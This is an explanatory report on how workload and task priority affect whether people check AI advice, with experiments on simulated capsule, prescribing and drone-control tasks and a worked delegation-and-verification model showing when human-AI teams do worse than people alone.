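# How task priority and workload affect whether people check AI advice, and when human-AI teams do worse than people alone

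## Workload, task priority and what it means to check AI advice

People who get advice from an AI system can act on it directly or compare it with other evidence first. Comparing takes time and attention, which most people at work also need for other tasks. Whether they check the advice therefore depends partly on how much else they have to do and which tasks matter most to them. How well the person and the AI perform together depends in turn on whether the person checks. Psychologists first studied this problem in aviation and process control, and wrote about "automation" and operators' "complacency" towards it. Researchers now study it with language models too.

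In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Each student had three tasks: work out which of nine faults had set off an alarm and send the matching repair order, record the carbon dioxide level once a minute, and click an icon as fast as possible whenever it appeared, roughly twice a minute. An automated aid gave 42 of the students a diagnosis with every alarm. They knew that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and the experimenters had told them to check its diagnoses. Checking meant opening two to four readings and sometimes making a test intervention as well. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

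Workload is how much attention and time a person's tasks demand. Task priority is how important one task is relative to the others the person is doing at the same time. It can be set by instructions, pay or the person's own sense of what matters. Workload and priority can change independently. If the experimenters had announced that the carbon dioxide log now counted double, the students' priorities would have changed while their workload stayed the same.

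Verification, or checking, means comparing AI advice with independent evidence before acting on it. Opening the capsule's readings is a check. People also treat asking the same chatbot again as a check, but its second answer is not independent evidence. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's answers. Some users hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the false information anyway.

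Reliance is acting on AI advice, or leaving a task to the AI, whether or not the advice is right. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude, so a person can rely on a system without trusting it much. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, point out that other work can draw people's attention away from an automated system even when they have little trust in it.

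A miss is a problem with no alert, and a person who overlooks the problem because no alert came makes an omission error. A false alarm is an alert with no problem behind it. Acting on a false alarm is a commission error, as is acting on any other wrong advice, such as the capsule aid's diagnosis. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) exposed medical students to both failures, using simulated software that gave no alert for a dangerous prescription and warned against a safe one.

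### Several tasks, a short deadline, a hard problem

Each of these raises workload, and researchers often group them under one name, such as "cognitive load", but they interfere with checking in different ways.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators with several tasks were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. The automation's reliability made no difference for operators with only one task.

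Time pressure is a limit on the time available for a task, and it can arise even when there is only one task. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance developers a single programming task, with either one hour or four to do it, and let them use any AI tools they liked. Developers with one hour reused the tool's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours, and they rejected output less often. The two groups rated their own cognitive load almost identically, so a deadline can evidently change how people treat AI output without their reporting a heavier load.

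Advice on a hard problem takes more work to check. In the capsule experiment, students opened 97.6% of the readings they needed when two were enough, and completed 91.1% of the necessary steps when the check also required intervening in the system. Difficulty matters even without a competing task. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a literature review, found overreliance in single tasks, typically ones where people had to make a diagnosis and the advice was complicated to verify. This contradicted the prevailing view that only multitasking produces overreliance. People also do worse alone on hard problems, so the same aid may help them more. In the first experiment of *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, where people classified shapes with and without automated cues, the aid improved efficiency more on difficult shapes. This advantage was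 less apparent in a second experiment that mixed the types of aid at random.

When an experiment changes two factors at once, researchers cannot tell which one caused the result. Manzey and colleagues describe such a case in earlier research with the same kind of simulation. Operators checked more when the aid would carry out its own repair unless they vetoed it, but only these operators had a fixed time window, so either the aid's authority or the time limit could explain the extra checking. In their prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues varied the amount of patient information and the presence of an interruption separately, and had students work without alerts under each condition.

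### How to tell whether somebody checked

The most direct way to measure checking is to list the information a proper check requires and count how much of it people consult. For every fault, Manzey and colleagues worked out which readings were needed to confirm or refute the aid's diagnosis. The software hid each reading until the student clicked on it, and the experimenters counted how many of the necessary readings the student had opened before ordering a repair. While the aid was right, students opened an average of 93.5% of them. However, a reading that opens on a click and vanishes after ten seconds takes more effort to consult than a dial on the wall, so the set-up may itself discourage some checking.

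Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the error. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it. Judging by the click record, these 11 had checked the diagnosis, but they either did not notice the contradiction or gave it no more weight than the aid's diagnosis.

Eye tracking can measure checking when the evidence is always in view. Merritt and colleagues reported that operators who missed automation failures looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. In separate experiments, other researchers tried to eliminate complacency by putting the monitoring task in the centre of the screen, but it persisted. Placing the evidence in front of people is therefore probably not enough to prevent complacency.

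Other researchers measure checking by time or clicks. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured how long prescribers kept drug references open, and found that this was a smaller share of the time when an alert system was running. Such measures can contradict each other. *Check the box!*, an experiment on selecting job applicants with AI support, recorded time, clicks and pages visited. On one level of the applicant data, participants who had heard about system errors averaged 121 seconds and 33 clicks, compared with 234 seconds and 28 clicks in the control group. A researcher who had recorded only time or only clicks could therefore have concluded that these participants checked less or more, depending on the measure. Neither difference may mean much, though, because the groups had only about 30 people each and results varied widely within them.

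Many studies count how often people override advice that the experimenters know to be wrong, without recording the checking itself. This measures overreliance well but checking only indirectly, since a person can check bad advice and still be fooled, or reject it without checking because of a firm prior opinion.

Agreement with the AI is even weaker evidence of checking. If the advice is right 19 times in 20, someone who checks every item perfectly will agree with it 19 times, and someone who never checks will agree all 20 times. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the related point that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already matched the advice. The rate at which people follow advice also doesn't determine how often the human-AI pair is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example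 of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and a person who follows it in two thirds of cases. The pair is right every time if the person overrides only wrong recommendations, but only a third of the time if the person overrides only correct ones.

The usual remedy is to have people answer alone, then show them the advice and let them revise. Researchers can then compute the share of answers that people switch, or the "weight of advice", which measures how far people shift towards the advice on a continuous scale (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*). Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They warn that switching rates, like agreement rates, don't account for whether the advice was correct. The procedure also has a weakness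 for studying workload, because it makes everyone do the task unaided first, which is the effort a busy person would be tempted to skip.

Open-ended work often has no single piece of advice to accept or reject. For programming, Padmakumar and colleagues scored reliance as the share of steps that the AI tool saved, using a language model to estimate how many steps the job would have taken without it. The score averaged 0.451 when developers had one hour and 0.308 when they had four. The share of AI-written code that developers kept was nearly three times as high under the one-hour limit (0.152 against 0.052), but the difference was not statistically significant, which may just reflect the small sample of 20 people per group. The researchers assumed that deadlines increase reliance and used this to validate their score, so the study is better evidence about the score than about deadlines.

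### Person alone, AI alone, person with AI

To judge whether AI advice helped, researchers compare the accuracy of people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI's advice. The first is the unaided baseline, and it must come from the same kind of people doing the same task under the same conditions. The AI's accuracy alone is what people would achieve if they always accepted its advice.

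Assisted people who outperform unaided people have gained from the AI. If they are still less accurate than the AI alone, their interventions reduce accuracy on balance. Outperforming both unaided people and the AI alone is a higher standard, which *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) discusses as complementarity. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds an upper limit, the score from combining the person's and the AI's information in the best possible way.

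Assisted accuracy has a simple structure. Let r be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let h1 be people's accuracy in those cases, and h0 their accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong. Then:

assisted accuracy = r × h1 + (1 − r) × h0

Good checking shows up mainly as a high h0. Break-even accuracy is the value of r at which assisted people do exactly as well as the unaided baseline, u. Setting the formula equal to u and collecting the terms in r gives r × (h1 − h0) = u − h0, and so:

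break-even accuracy = (u − h0) / (h1 − h0)

This assumes that people do better when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

A hypothetical insurance clerk sorts valid claims from invalid ones and gets 80% right alone. With AI advice, the clerk gets 95% right when the AI is right (h1) and 45% right when it is wrong (h0). The AI's break-even accuracy is (0.80 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45), or 0.70. An AI that is right 90% of the time raises the clerk's accuracy to 90%, and one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to 75%. The AI can be somewhat less accurate than the clerk without lowering the clerk's accuracy, because the clerk catches nearly half of its errors. If the clerk accepted all the advice, h1 would be 1 and h0 would be 0, and the AI would have to be as accurate as the clerk to break even.

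If the clerk must also answer a telephone, checking suffers and h0 drops to 0.25. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the clerk now scores 74%. This is below the 80% the clerk scored without AI on quieter days, but the telephone may also lower the unaided score, u. If u falls to 65%, the AI clearly helps, and break-even accuracy falls to about 0.57. If u stays at 80%, the AI does harm. Telling these cases apart requires measuring u while the clerk is also answering the telephone.

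Published comparisons do not always meet this condition. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people working alone had 25 seconds per decision, longer than the assisted groups had on average. People alone were right 61.9% of the time, the AI 60%, and two of the assisted groups 61% and 61.9%, but because of the difference in time, these figures do not establish that the AI gave no benefit. A low h0 also does not prove overreliance by itself. In one set of the cases that the AI got wrong in this experiment, unaided people were right only 29.8% of the time, so those cases were hard even without AI advice.

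The capsule experiment has a sound baseline, because the students without the aid had the same three tasks. They diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly. Students with the aid diagnosed practically all faults correctly when the aid was right, and 24 of 42 did so when it was wrong, so break-even accuracy is roughly 0.79. In the block with the wrong diagnosis, the aid was right about six faults out of seven. The assisted students therefore still did slightly better overall, at about 94%, despite doing far worse on the fault that the aid got wrong. However, the estimate of h0 rests on a single fault, which was the aid's first error. An aid that failed one time in five would probably have made the students warier. Merritt and colleagues cite research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people working manually. Since h0 can shift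 with r, a break-even figure is safest for an AI about as accurate as the one in the experiment.

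## When a check is worth its cost: a model with numbers

Checking AI advice always takes effort, but it helps only when it catches an error. People who stop checking when they are busy may therefore be acting reasonably. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain from it, such as money or professional accomplishment, and tend to overrely on AI when engaging isn't worth the effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model on a similar premise, in which a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check its output.

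### The worker's choice

The worker chooses d, the probability of handing the task to the AI, and s, the effort put into checking the AI's output. Both are between 0 and 1. A worker who finds an error discards the output and does the task from scratch.

Let u be the worker's chance of success without the AI and r the AI's chance of being right, as in the formula for break-even accuracy. Let φ(s) be the chance that a worker who puts effort s into checking catches an error if there is one. This chance is zero without effort and rises with s at a falling rate, because the worker catches the obvious errors in the first few minutes and finding the others takes slower work, such as redoing calculations or asking an expert.

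The task can succeed in three ways: the worker does it correctly by hand, the AI gets it right, or the worker catches the AI's error and then does the task correctly. Adding up the probabilities gives:

success = (1 − d) × u + d × r + d × (1 − r) × φ(s) × u

Doing the task by hand costs the worker W, checking costs k(s), and a worker who catches an error has to pay W after all. If the AI itself costs nothing to run, then:

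cost = (1 − d) × W + d × [k(s) + (1 − r) × φ(s) × W]

Success is worth b to the worker, and failure costs the worker l. The worker picks the d and s that give the highest value of:

b × success − l × (1 − success) − cost

Only the sum b + l, the stakes, affects the choice. It measures how much better off the worker is after a success than after a failure. The institution that employs the worker judges the result by the same kind of formula, but it has its own values for success and failure and bears only part of the worker's cost. The institution doesn't control d or s.

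### A weak checker and a strong checker

In the default example of Huang and colleagues, the worker alone is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure costs 6, so the stakes are 14. Checking effort s costs exactly s, and the chance of catching an error is:

φ(s) = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2as)

The variable *a* measures how good the worker is at catching errors. The cost of doing the task by hand ranges from 5 for the least efficient worker to 0 for the most efficient. A worker in the middle has a cost of 2.5.

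Doing the task by hand is worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0 to this worker. Giving it to the AI and accepting the answer unchecked is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. The worker therefore prefers the AI even though it is less accurate. At stakes of 14, losing ten percentage points of accuracy reduces the expected value by 0.10 × 14 = 1.4, which is less than the 2.5 saved in effort.

The next question is whether to check as well. Catching an error gives the worker a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, at the price of doing the task by hand, so it is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so the net gain from checking is:

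0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s = 2.8 × φ(s) − s

For a weak checker with a = 0.1, the first bit of effort returns 2.8 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.56 per unit, less than the 1 per unit needed to justify it. Further effort returns even less, so this worker delegates without checking, and success falls from 75% to 65%. Checking is worthwhile only when a is above about 0.18.

For a strong checker with a = 1, the first bit of effort returns 5.6 per unit. The return then falls as effort rises, and the best stopping point is where it equals the cost:

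5.6 / (1 + 2s)² = 1, so s = (√5.6 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.68

(The paper's general formula gives 0.67 because it omits a factor of 2.) At this effort the worker catches about 58% of the AI's errors and succeeds 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.577 × 0.75 = 80.2% of the time, more often than either the worker or the AI alone. Maximum effort would raise this to 82.5%, but the gain wouldn't be worth the extra effort to the worker.

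Workers whose a is between about 0.18 and 0.47 do check, but they still succeed less often than they would by hand. Near the top of this range, their effort is about 0.66, almost as high as the strong checker's. We therefore can't tell much from people's effort about whether they check well enough. Some students in the capsule experiment opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. In the model's terms, they had a high s but a low a.

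### Adding load, then lowering priority

Huang and colleagues represent a shortage of time or attention as a limit on how much the worker can give to checking. Suppose other tasks leave the strong checker no more than 0.2 for checking. The worker then catches 1 − 1/1.4 = 28.6% of the AI's errors and succeeds 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.286 × 0.75 = 72.5% of the time, slightly less than the 75% for work by hand. A looser limit of 0.6 does little harm, since the strong checker still succeeds 79.3% of the time. Success drops below 75% only when the limit is under about 0.31.

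The limit also raises the break-even accuracy, which is how often the AI must be right for the strong checker to do as well with it as alone. When the AI is wrong, the strong checker ends up with the right answer 43% of the time without the limit and 21% of the time with it, so break-even accuracy rises from 56% to 68%. An AI that is right 65% of the time therefore helps this worker without the limit and lowers their accuracy with it, if the worker would still get 75% right alone under the limit.

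The model does not include task priority. This report treats a task's priority as its stakes, which follows from the formula but is not one of Huang and colleagues' results. If the worker's other tasks become more valuable, each unit of effort spent on this one costs more. Multiplying all the costs by 2.8 changes the worker's choice in the same way as dividing the stakes by 2.8, from 14 to 5.

Suppose success is worth 4 and failure loses 1, so the stakes are 5. Catching an error is then worth 5 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 1.25. The strong checker's first bit of effort returns 0.35 × 1.25 × 2 = 0.875 per unit, which is too little to justify the effort, so even this worker stops checking and succeeds 65% of the time. Checking declines gradually as the stakes fall. With stakes of 10, the strong checker puts in 0.44 units of effort and succeeds 77% of the time. With stakes of 7, effort drops to 0.19 and success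 to 72%. Below stakes of about 5.2, the strong checker doesn't check at all.

High workload and low priority both reduce checking, but they require different remedies. Given more time, the worker with a limit of 0.2 would check more, while the worker with low stakes would spend it on something else.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measures the same trade-off in minutes. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. If a missed error wasted only 60 minutes, the threshold would be 10%. If the AI were wrong one time in 20, its advice would be worth checking for about nine minutes in the first case and not at all in the second.

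### Why behavior can change suddenly

For any given checking effort, the worker's payoff is a straight line in d, so the best choice is always to delegate if the line slopes up and never to delegate if it slopes down. Workers therefore use one of three workflows: doing the task by hand, delegating without checking, or delegating with checking. A small change in circumstances can reverse the slope and move a worker from one workflow to another.

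The weak checker, for example, gives up 1.4 in expected value by delegating, so this worker switches to delegating when the cost of doing the task by hand passes 1.4. At a cost of 1.39, the worker does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. At 1.41, the worker delegates everything, unchecked, and succeeds 65% of the time. The worker is almost indifferent between the two at this point, so making the task slightly more tiring would be enough to lower the success rate by ten percentage points.

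A better AI can also lower the success rate. A weak checker whose cost by hand is 1.0 does the task by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time, and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating becomes the better option for this worker, and success drops to 70%. Becoming a better checker can also lower success, though only slightly. When the same worker's a rises from 0.35 to 0.36, checked delegation becomes more attractive than work by hand, and success drops from 75% to about 74.3%.

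When workers already delegate and check, a better AI raises success by less than its own improvement would suggest, because they check less. If the AI in the main example improves from 65% to 80% accuracy, the strong checker cuts their checking effort from 0.68 to 0.39. The AI makes 43% fewer errors, but only 24% fewer get past the worker. In Lijo's model, where the chance of catching an error follows a different curve, the reduction in checking cancels the improvement completely until the AI is good enough that workers stop checking.

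Real behavior probably changes less abruptly than behavior in the model. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of d, some workers delegate only part of the time, and the jump becomes a gradual change. But checking can start or stop suddenly if a brief check is almost useless, as when a reviewer has to read a whole contract before they can see any error in it.

Lijo tested his model on an AI reviewer, which checked figures in short financial briefs that another AI had drafted. The reviewer was told how often the drafts contained an error, and that it could look up as many as nine figures at 3 minutes each. In 96% of the reviews it looked up either none or all nine. A single lookup caught about a third of the errors, so partial checks had some value, and the payoffs didn't justify such a sharp all-or-nothing pattern. The experiment used one AI model and stated the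 time per lookup in its instructions, and people may well behave differently.

### Rational for the worker, bad for the institution

In the default example, success is worth 14 to the institution and failure costs it 12, so its stakes are 26 against the worker's 14. It bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. Putting each of the cases above into both formulas gives:

| Case | What the worker does | Success | Value to worker | Value to institution |
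|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Weak checker | Delegates, no checking | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Strong checker | Delegates, effort 0.68 | 80.2% | 4.03 | 8.48 |
| Strong checker, effort limited to 0.2 | Delegates, effort 0.2 | 72.5% | 3.70 | 6.72 |
| Strong checker, stakes cut to 5 | Delegates, no checking | 65% | 2.25 | 4.90 |

The worker gains from the AI in every case, including the last row, because with the lower stakes doing the task by hand would be worth only 0.25. The institution gains only from the strong checker who has enough time and reason to check. If it could dictate the workflow, it would have the weak checker do the task by hand and the strong checker check with maximum effort.

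Each of these workers knows how accurate the AI is and how likely a check is to catch an error, and picks the option that is best for them, so none of them is biased or careless. The institution loses because it has more at stake in each error than the worker, while the worker bears most of the cost of preventing it. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. If the worker and the institution had identical stakes and costs, access to the AI could never leave the institution worse off, because the worker would use it only when that benefited both.

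Accuracy could still fall in that case. An employer with the same stakes and checking effort as the weak checker would accept 65% instead of 75%, because the effort saved would be worth more than the errors. Lower accuracy with AI therefore doesn't prove that the arrangement is bad. That judgment depends on the value placed on errors and time, which may differ between the worker and the institution or its customers. Telling workers that the AI makes mistakes would not change the outcome in the table, since they already know. Higher stakes for the worker or checks that take less effort could change it, and experiments on pay and changes to how work is organized are both relevant here.

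### Would the worker have reached 75% without the AI?

The strong checker's fall to 72.5% doesn't show that a busy person does worse with AI than without it, because a person who can spend only 0.2 on checking could hardly have spent 2.5 on doing the task by hand. The limit in Huang and colleagues' formula applies to both checking and doing the task by hand, so here it rules out the latter. In their example, with a limit of 0.6, some workers who would otherwise have done the task by hand delegate it unchecked because doing it themselves would exceed the limit.

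The model therefore has no unaided baseline for a busy worker. A worker in the model either does the task with full effort and a 75% chance of success or doesn't do it at all, whereas a real person in a hurry would do a quicker and worse job. Suppose the load lowers the worker's accuracy to u, both when they work unaided and when they redo the AI's errors. Assisted success is then 0.65 + 0.1 × u, which is higher than u when u is below about 72%. The AI would therefore lower this worker's accuracy only if the load had barely reduced their unaided accuracy.

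The 75% is still the right comparison when an employer introduces the AI and then fills the time it frees with other tasks, because without the AI the worker would have had the full 2.5 for this task. Together, the two changes lower success from 75% to 72.5%, and measuring the AI's effect under the new load would miss this drop.

The limit also leaves out the cost of correcting errors. The worker with 0.2 to spend catches an error in 10% of all tasks and then redoes each of those tasks at a cost of 2.5. A worker with no time to redo them could only withhold the faulty output, and success would stay at 65%.

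The low-priority case has a similar problem. Unaided accuracy in the model stays at 75% however little the task matters, but people who care less about a task would presumably also do it less carefully without AI. The drop from 75% to 65% therefore probably overstates the harm the AI does when priority is low.

### One worker, one task

Huang and colleagues describe their work as structural and do not estimate the size of these effects in practice. Because the default values are illustrative, the percentages above show only the direction of each effect.

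The paper shows how one might fit the model to data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone got every diagnosis right in 17 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15. The paper infers from this that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate rests on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. The model also assumes that delegating saves effort, whereas the clinician spent longer on each case with the AI than without it, so the times had to be adjusted.

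The model also assumes that workers never overrule the AI when it is right, so h1 in the earlier formula is always 1. Huang and colleagues dropped cases of such overruling from the X-ray data, where they made up 4.9% of the total. Under this assumption, more checking can only raise accuracy, but real checkers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The main example assumes that the worker knows how accurate the AI is. When Huang and colleagues extend the model to let the worker overestimate the AI, over-delegation becomes more common. A strong checker who believed that the AI was right 90% of the time, when the true figure was 65%, would put in an effort of only 0.13 and succeed 70.5% of the time. This worker has enough time and high stakes, so too little checking does not by itself show that workload is high or priority is low. Learning how accurate the AI is also takes many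 checks. Lijo calculates that a worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the AI is wrong less than 0.85% of the time.

A person with several tasks has to divide a limited supply of effort among them, so checking one item leaves less for another that might need it more. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates people who check search results using a limited budget of effort that partly recovers between sessions. When too little of the budget is left for a check, the simulated user accepts the item unchecked, even if checking it would have been worthwhile. Users with this limited budget checked 34.5% of items, compared with 70.2% when the budget was unlimited. These simulated figures don't measure how often real people check, but the simulation shows how the order in which items arrive can determine which ones get checked.

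Other people's habits also affect whether someone checks AI advice. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a population in which each person solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer or verifies it. Accepting without checking becomes more attractive as more of a person's neighbors do it, so checking could decline even if nobody's workload or priorities changed.

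*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents an older model that calculates how often an operator in a flight simulation should look at each of several tasks, and the penalty for deviating from this. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent. Calling an operator complacent implies that the operator should have checked more, so researchers who make this claim first need to work out how much checking would have been best given the operator's other tasks.

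## Drone operators with an AI alert system

The model predicts that people check AI advice less when they have more to do and when the task matters less to them. Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, varied both in one experiment. Thirty people ran a simulated control station for drones, handling several tasks at once. An AI system helped with one task by raising alerts, but many of them were false, and it missed some problems. It could also reroute a drone automatically, and it offered simple explanations.

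Each participant worked in all six conditions, which combined low, medium or high workload with high or low priority for the AI-assisted task. The differences between conditions therefore can't come from some groups having more skilled operators.

### The operator's job

*Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload*, an earlier paper by Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues, including Riggs, describes a simulator of the same kind. It had no AI system, but it shows what the work is like. Twenty-one students managed up to 16 drones in 15-minute scenarios. Their main task was to watch the drones' video feeds and press a button when a target appeared. Each feed was active for 10 seconds at a time, and about one active feed in five showed a target. When a drone headed for a no-fly zone, the student had 15 to 20 seconds to choose a new route. Students also had to fix each fuel leak within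 10 seconds and answer chat messages. One of these three secondary tasks came up about every 20 seconds.

Devlin and colleagues set the workload by the number of active feeds, with 3 to 5 for low workload and 13 to 16 for high. They set priority by telling students that finding targets came first, and by awarding points. Students earned 100 points for spotting a target and 30 for a successful reroute, and lost 100 for failing at either. The stakes, as the model defines them, were therefore 200 points for a target and 130 for a reroute, a smaller difference than the instruction might suggest. A drone that entered a no-fly zone also stopped working for the rest of the scenario, so a student who neglected rerouting could lose the chance to earn points for targets in that drone's video feed.

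High workload hurt the students' performance mainly on target detection, the task that was supposed to come first. Their accuracy on targets averaged 87.8% in periods of low workload and 63.7% in periods of high workload, while their accuracy on the secondary tasks averaged 95.1% and 94.1%. Target detection probably suffered most because it was the task that the extra feeds made harder. Still, the students kept up the secondary tasks while missing many targets, so people may not act on the priorities an experimenter gives them. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) point out in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* that earlier attempts to change priorities had mixed results, and that spoken instructions alone often had little effect.

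### Five measures and what they reveal about checking

Alami and colleagues recorded accuracy and whether operators used automatic rerouting, caught the AI's misses, identified false alerts, and used the explanations. Accuracy alone can't show whether operators checked the alerts, because someone who blindly accepts a correct alert scores as well as someone who examines it first.

The number of times an operator uses automatic rerouting is a measure of reliance. In the terms of Huang and colleagues' model, each use shows that the operator delegated the task, but not whether the operator checked before or after delegating. An operator who checks the drone's path, confirms that it leads into a no-fly zone and then lets the AI choose the detour is counted the same way as one who lets the AI do it without looking.

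To detect a miss, an operator has to look for problems without being prompted by an alert. A low detection rate therefore suggests that operators have stopped monitoring the task themselves, perhaps because they trusted the alerts or had no time to look. The detection rate alone can't separate these reasons, but comparing conditions with different workloads helps.

Identifying false alerts comes closest to verification as defined here, because the operator has to compare an alert with what the drone is doing. But it counts only successful checks, and a hurried operator could look at the map and misread it, much as some students in the capsule experiment misjudged their readings. The measure can also overstate how often operators check, because one who distrusted the system and dismissed every alert would "identify" all the false ones without checking any. It is therefore most informative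 alongside the number of real alerts that the operator wrongly dismissed.

Researchers on explainable AI sometimes distinguish three levels of explanation: what a system did or detected, why it did so, and what it would do next or in other circumstances. Alami and colleagues used the first and most basic level, which gives the operator perceptual information. Such an explanation can lead the operator to check an alert if it shows which drone or part of the map to look at, but reading it is not itself a check, because it comes from the same system as the alert.

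### Busier operators relied more and verified less

Higher workload significantly reduced performance on the AI-assisted task and increased reliance on the AI, especially when that task had low priority. Busier operators verified fewer alerts, even though the system raised many false ones. Task priority significantly affected how much operators used the explanations, but workload did not.

Huang and colleagues model a shortage of time as a fixed limit on how much a worker can check one task, but an operator with several tasks can choose where to save time. If the AI-assisted task has the highest priority, the operator can keep checking it and answer the chat messages late. If it has the lowest priority, checking it is one of the first things the operator drops. The same increase in workload can therefore lead to much more reliance on AI in one task than in another. Devlin and colleagues similarly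 explain their own results by saying that people judge how much mental effort a situation requires and adjust their effort accordingly.

As workload rose, people verified alerts less often, but their use of explanations did not change significantly. This suggests that lack of time was not the main reason they skipped explanations. Whether the task was worth the effort seems to have mattered more. However, an experiment with 30 people can miss a moderate effect. Two opposite effects may also have cancelled out, because a busy operator has less time to read an explanation but more use for a quick summary of the situation. Whatever the reason, the different results for the two behaviors show that how often people open explanations is a poor substitute for measuring how often they verify alerts.

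### When relying on alerts is sensible

Alami and colleagues call the increased reliance on alerts "proper offloading", but see a problem in the reduced verification. An operator who stops scanning for problems and looks only when an alert comes is easy to confuse with one who acts on the alert without looking at all.

Suppose that 18 drones head for no-fly zones over 15 minutes, as in the scenarios of Devlin and colleagues. A hypothetical AI system flags 17 of them and also raises 12 false alerts. An operator without the system glances at the map every 10 seconds. At two seconds each, these 90 glances take three minutes. An operator who looks only after an alert makes 29 glances, which take 58 seconds. This leaves about two more minutes for other work, but the operator misses one drone. Relying on the alerts is better if two more minutes of other work matter more than catching that drone.

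An operator who accepts every alert without looking saves the remaining 58 seconds as well, but now reroutes 12 drones for no reason. If *f* is the share of alerts that are false, *c* the cost of a check and *w* the cost of a needless reroute, then checking pays when:

f × w > c

Here *f* is 12/29, or 41%, and *c* is two seconds. Checking is worthwhile only if a needless reroute is worse for the operator than losing 4.8 seconds. This threshold falls as the false alert rate rises, so less verification is more worrying when that rate is high.

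Whether the operators in the experiment checked too little therefore depends on the penalty for a needless reroute. In the earlier simulator, students lost points when a drone flew through a no-fly zone but not when they changed a route unnecessarily. Under that scoring, accepting every alert would be a reasonable policy for a busy person, partly because someone who checks in a hurry might dismiss a real alert and lose the drone. Outside the laboratory, the same policy could be bad, because a drone on a needless detour burns fuel and may leave the area it was supposed to watch.

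### No condition without the AI

The experiment's six conditions combined three levels of workload with two of priority, and operators had the AI in all of them, so there was no unaided baseline. Assisted operators did worse as workload rose, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better alone. In the earlier study by Devlin and colleagues, which involved no AI, accuracy across all tasks was 85.8% under constant low workload and 73% under constant high workload. The AI in the later experiment may have reduced a similar decline, made it worse or had no effect on it.

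Borrowing a baseline from another experiment would not solve this, because unaided accuracy varied even with the same simulator, students and number of active drones. Students averaged about 82% in busy periods that alternated with quiet ones, and 73% when they were busy throughout. Devlin and colleagues attribute the difference to the changes in workload, which may help people regulate their effort. But all the students did the constant scenarios on the first day and the changing ones on the second, so practice could explain some or all of the difference. A gap of nine percentage points between two unaided conditions could easily hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

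In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) had 25 students, most of them in military training, command simulated missions in which three semi-autonomous drones searched for missiles along a convoy's route. An eye tracker followed where the students looked. If a student did not notice an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display showed a message, changed color or blinked. Each student commanded one mission with these cues and one without, in balanced order, and the experimenters interrupted both missions twice with other work. Students performed significantly better with the cues, although 88% of them did not notice the cues.

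This is a fairer test of whether the aid helped, but the aid was different. The cues pointed to real changes and appeared only when the commander seemed to have overlooked one. Commanders had little reason to verify them, whereas the operators in Alami and colleagues' experiment had to work out which alerts were false. Jei and colleagues found that drawing a busy person's attention to a real problem can improve decisions, but we can't conclude from this that a system with many false alerts would do the same.

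In the eye-tracking data, students who looked longer and more often at the critical parts of the screen tended to perform worse. In the capsule experiment, by contrast, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had spent more time on each reading. People may look longer because they are checking carefully or because they are struggling to understand the display, so looking time is hard to interpret as a measure of checking without knowing what they concluded from the evidence.

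### Can training keep people checking?

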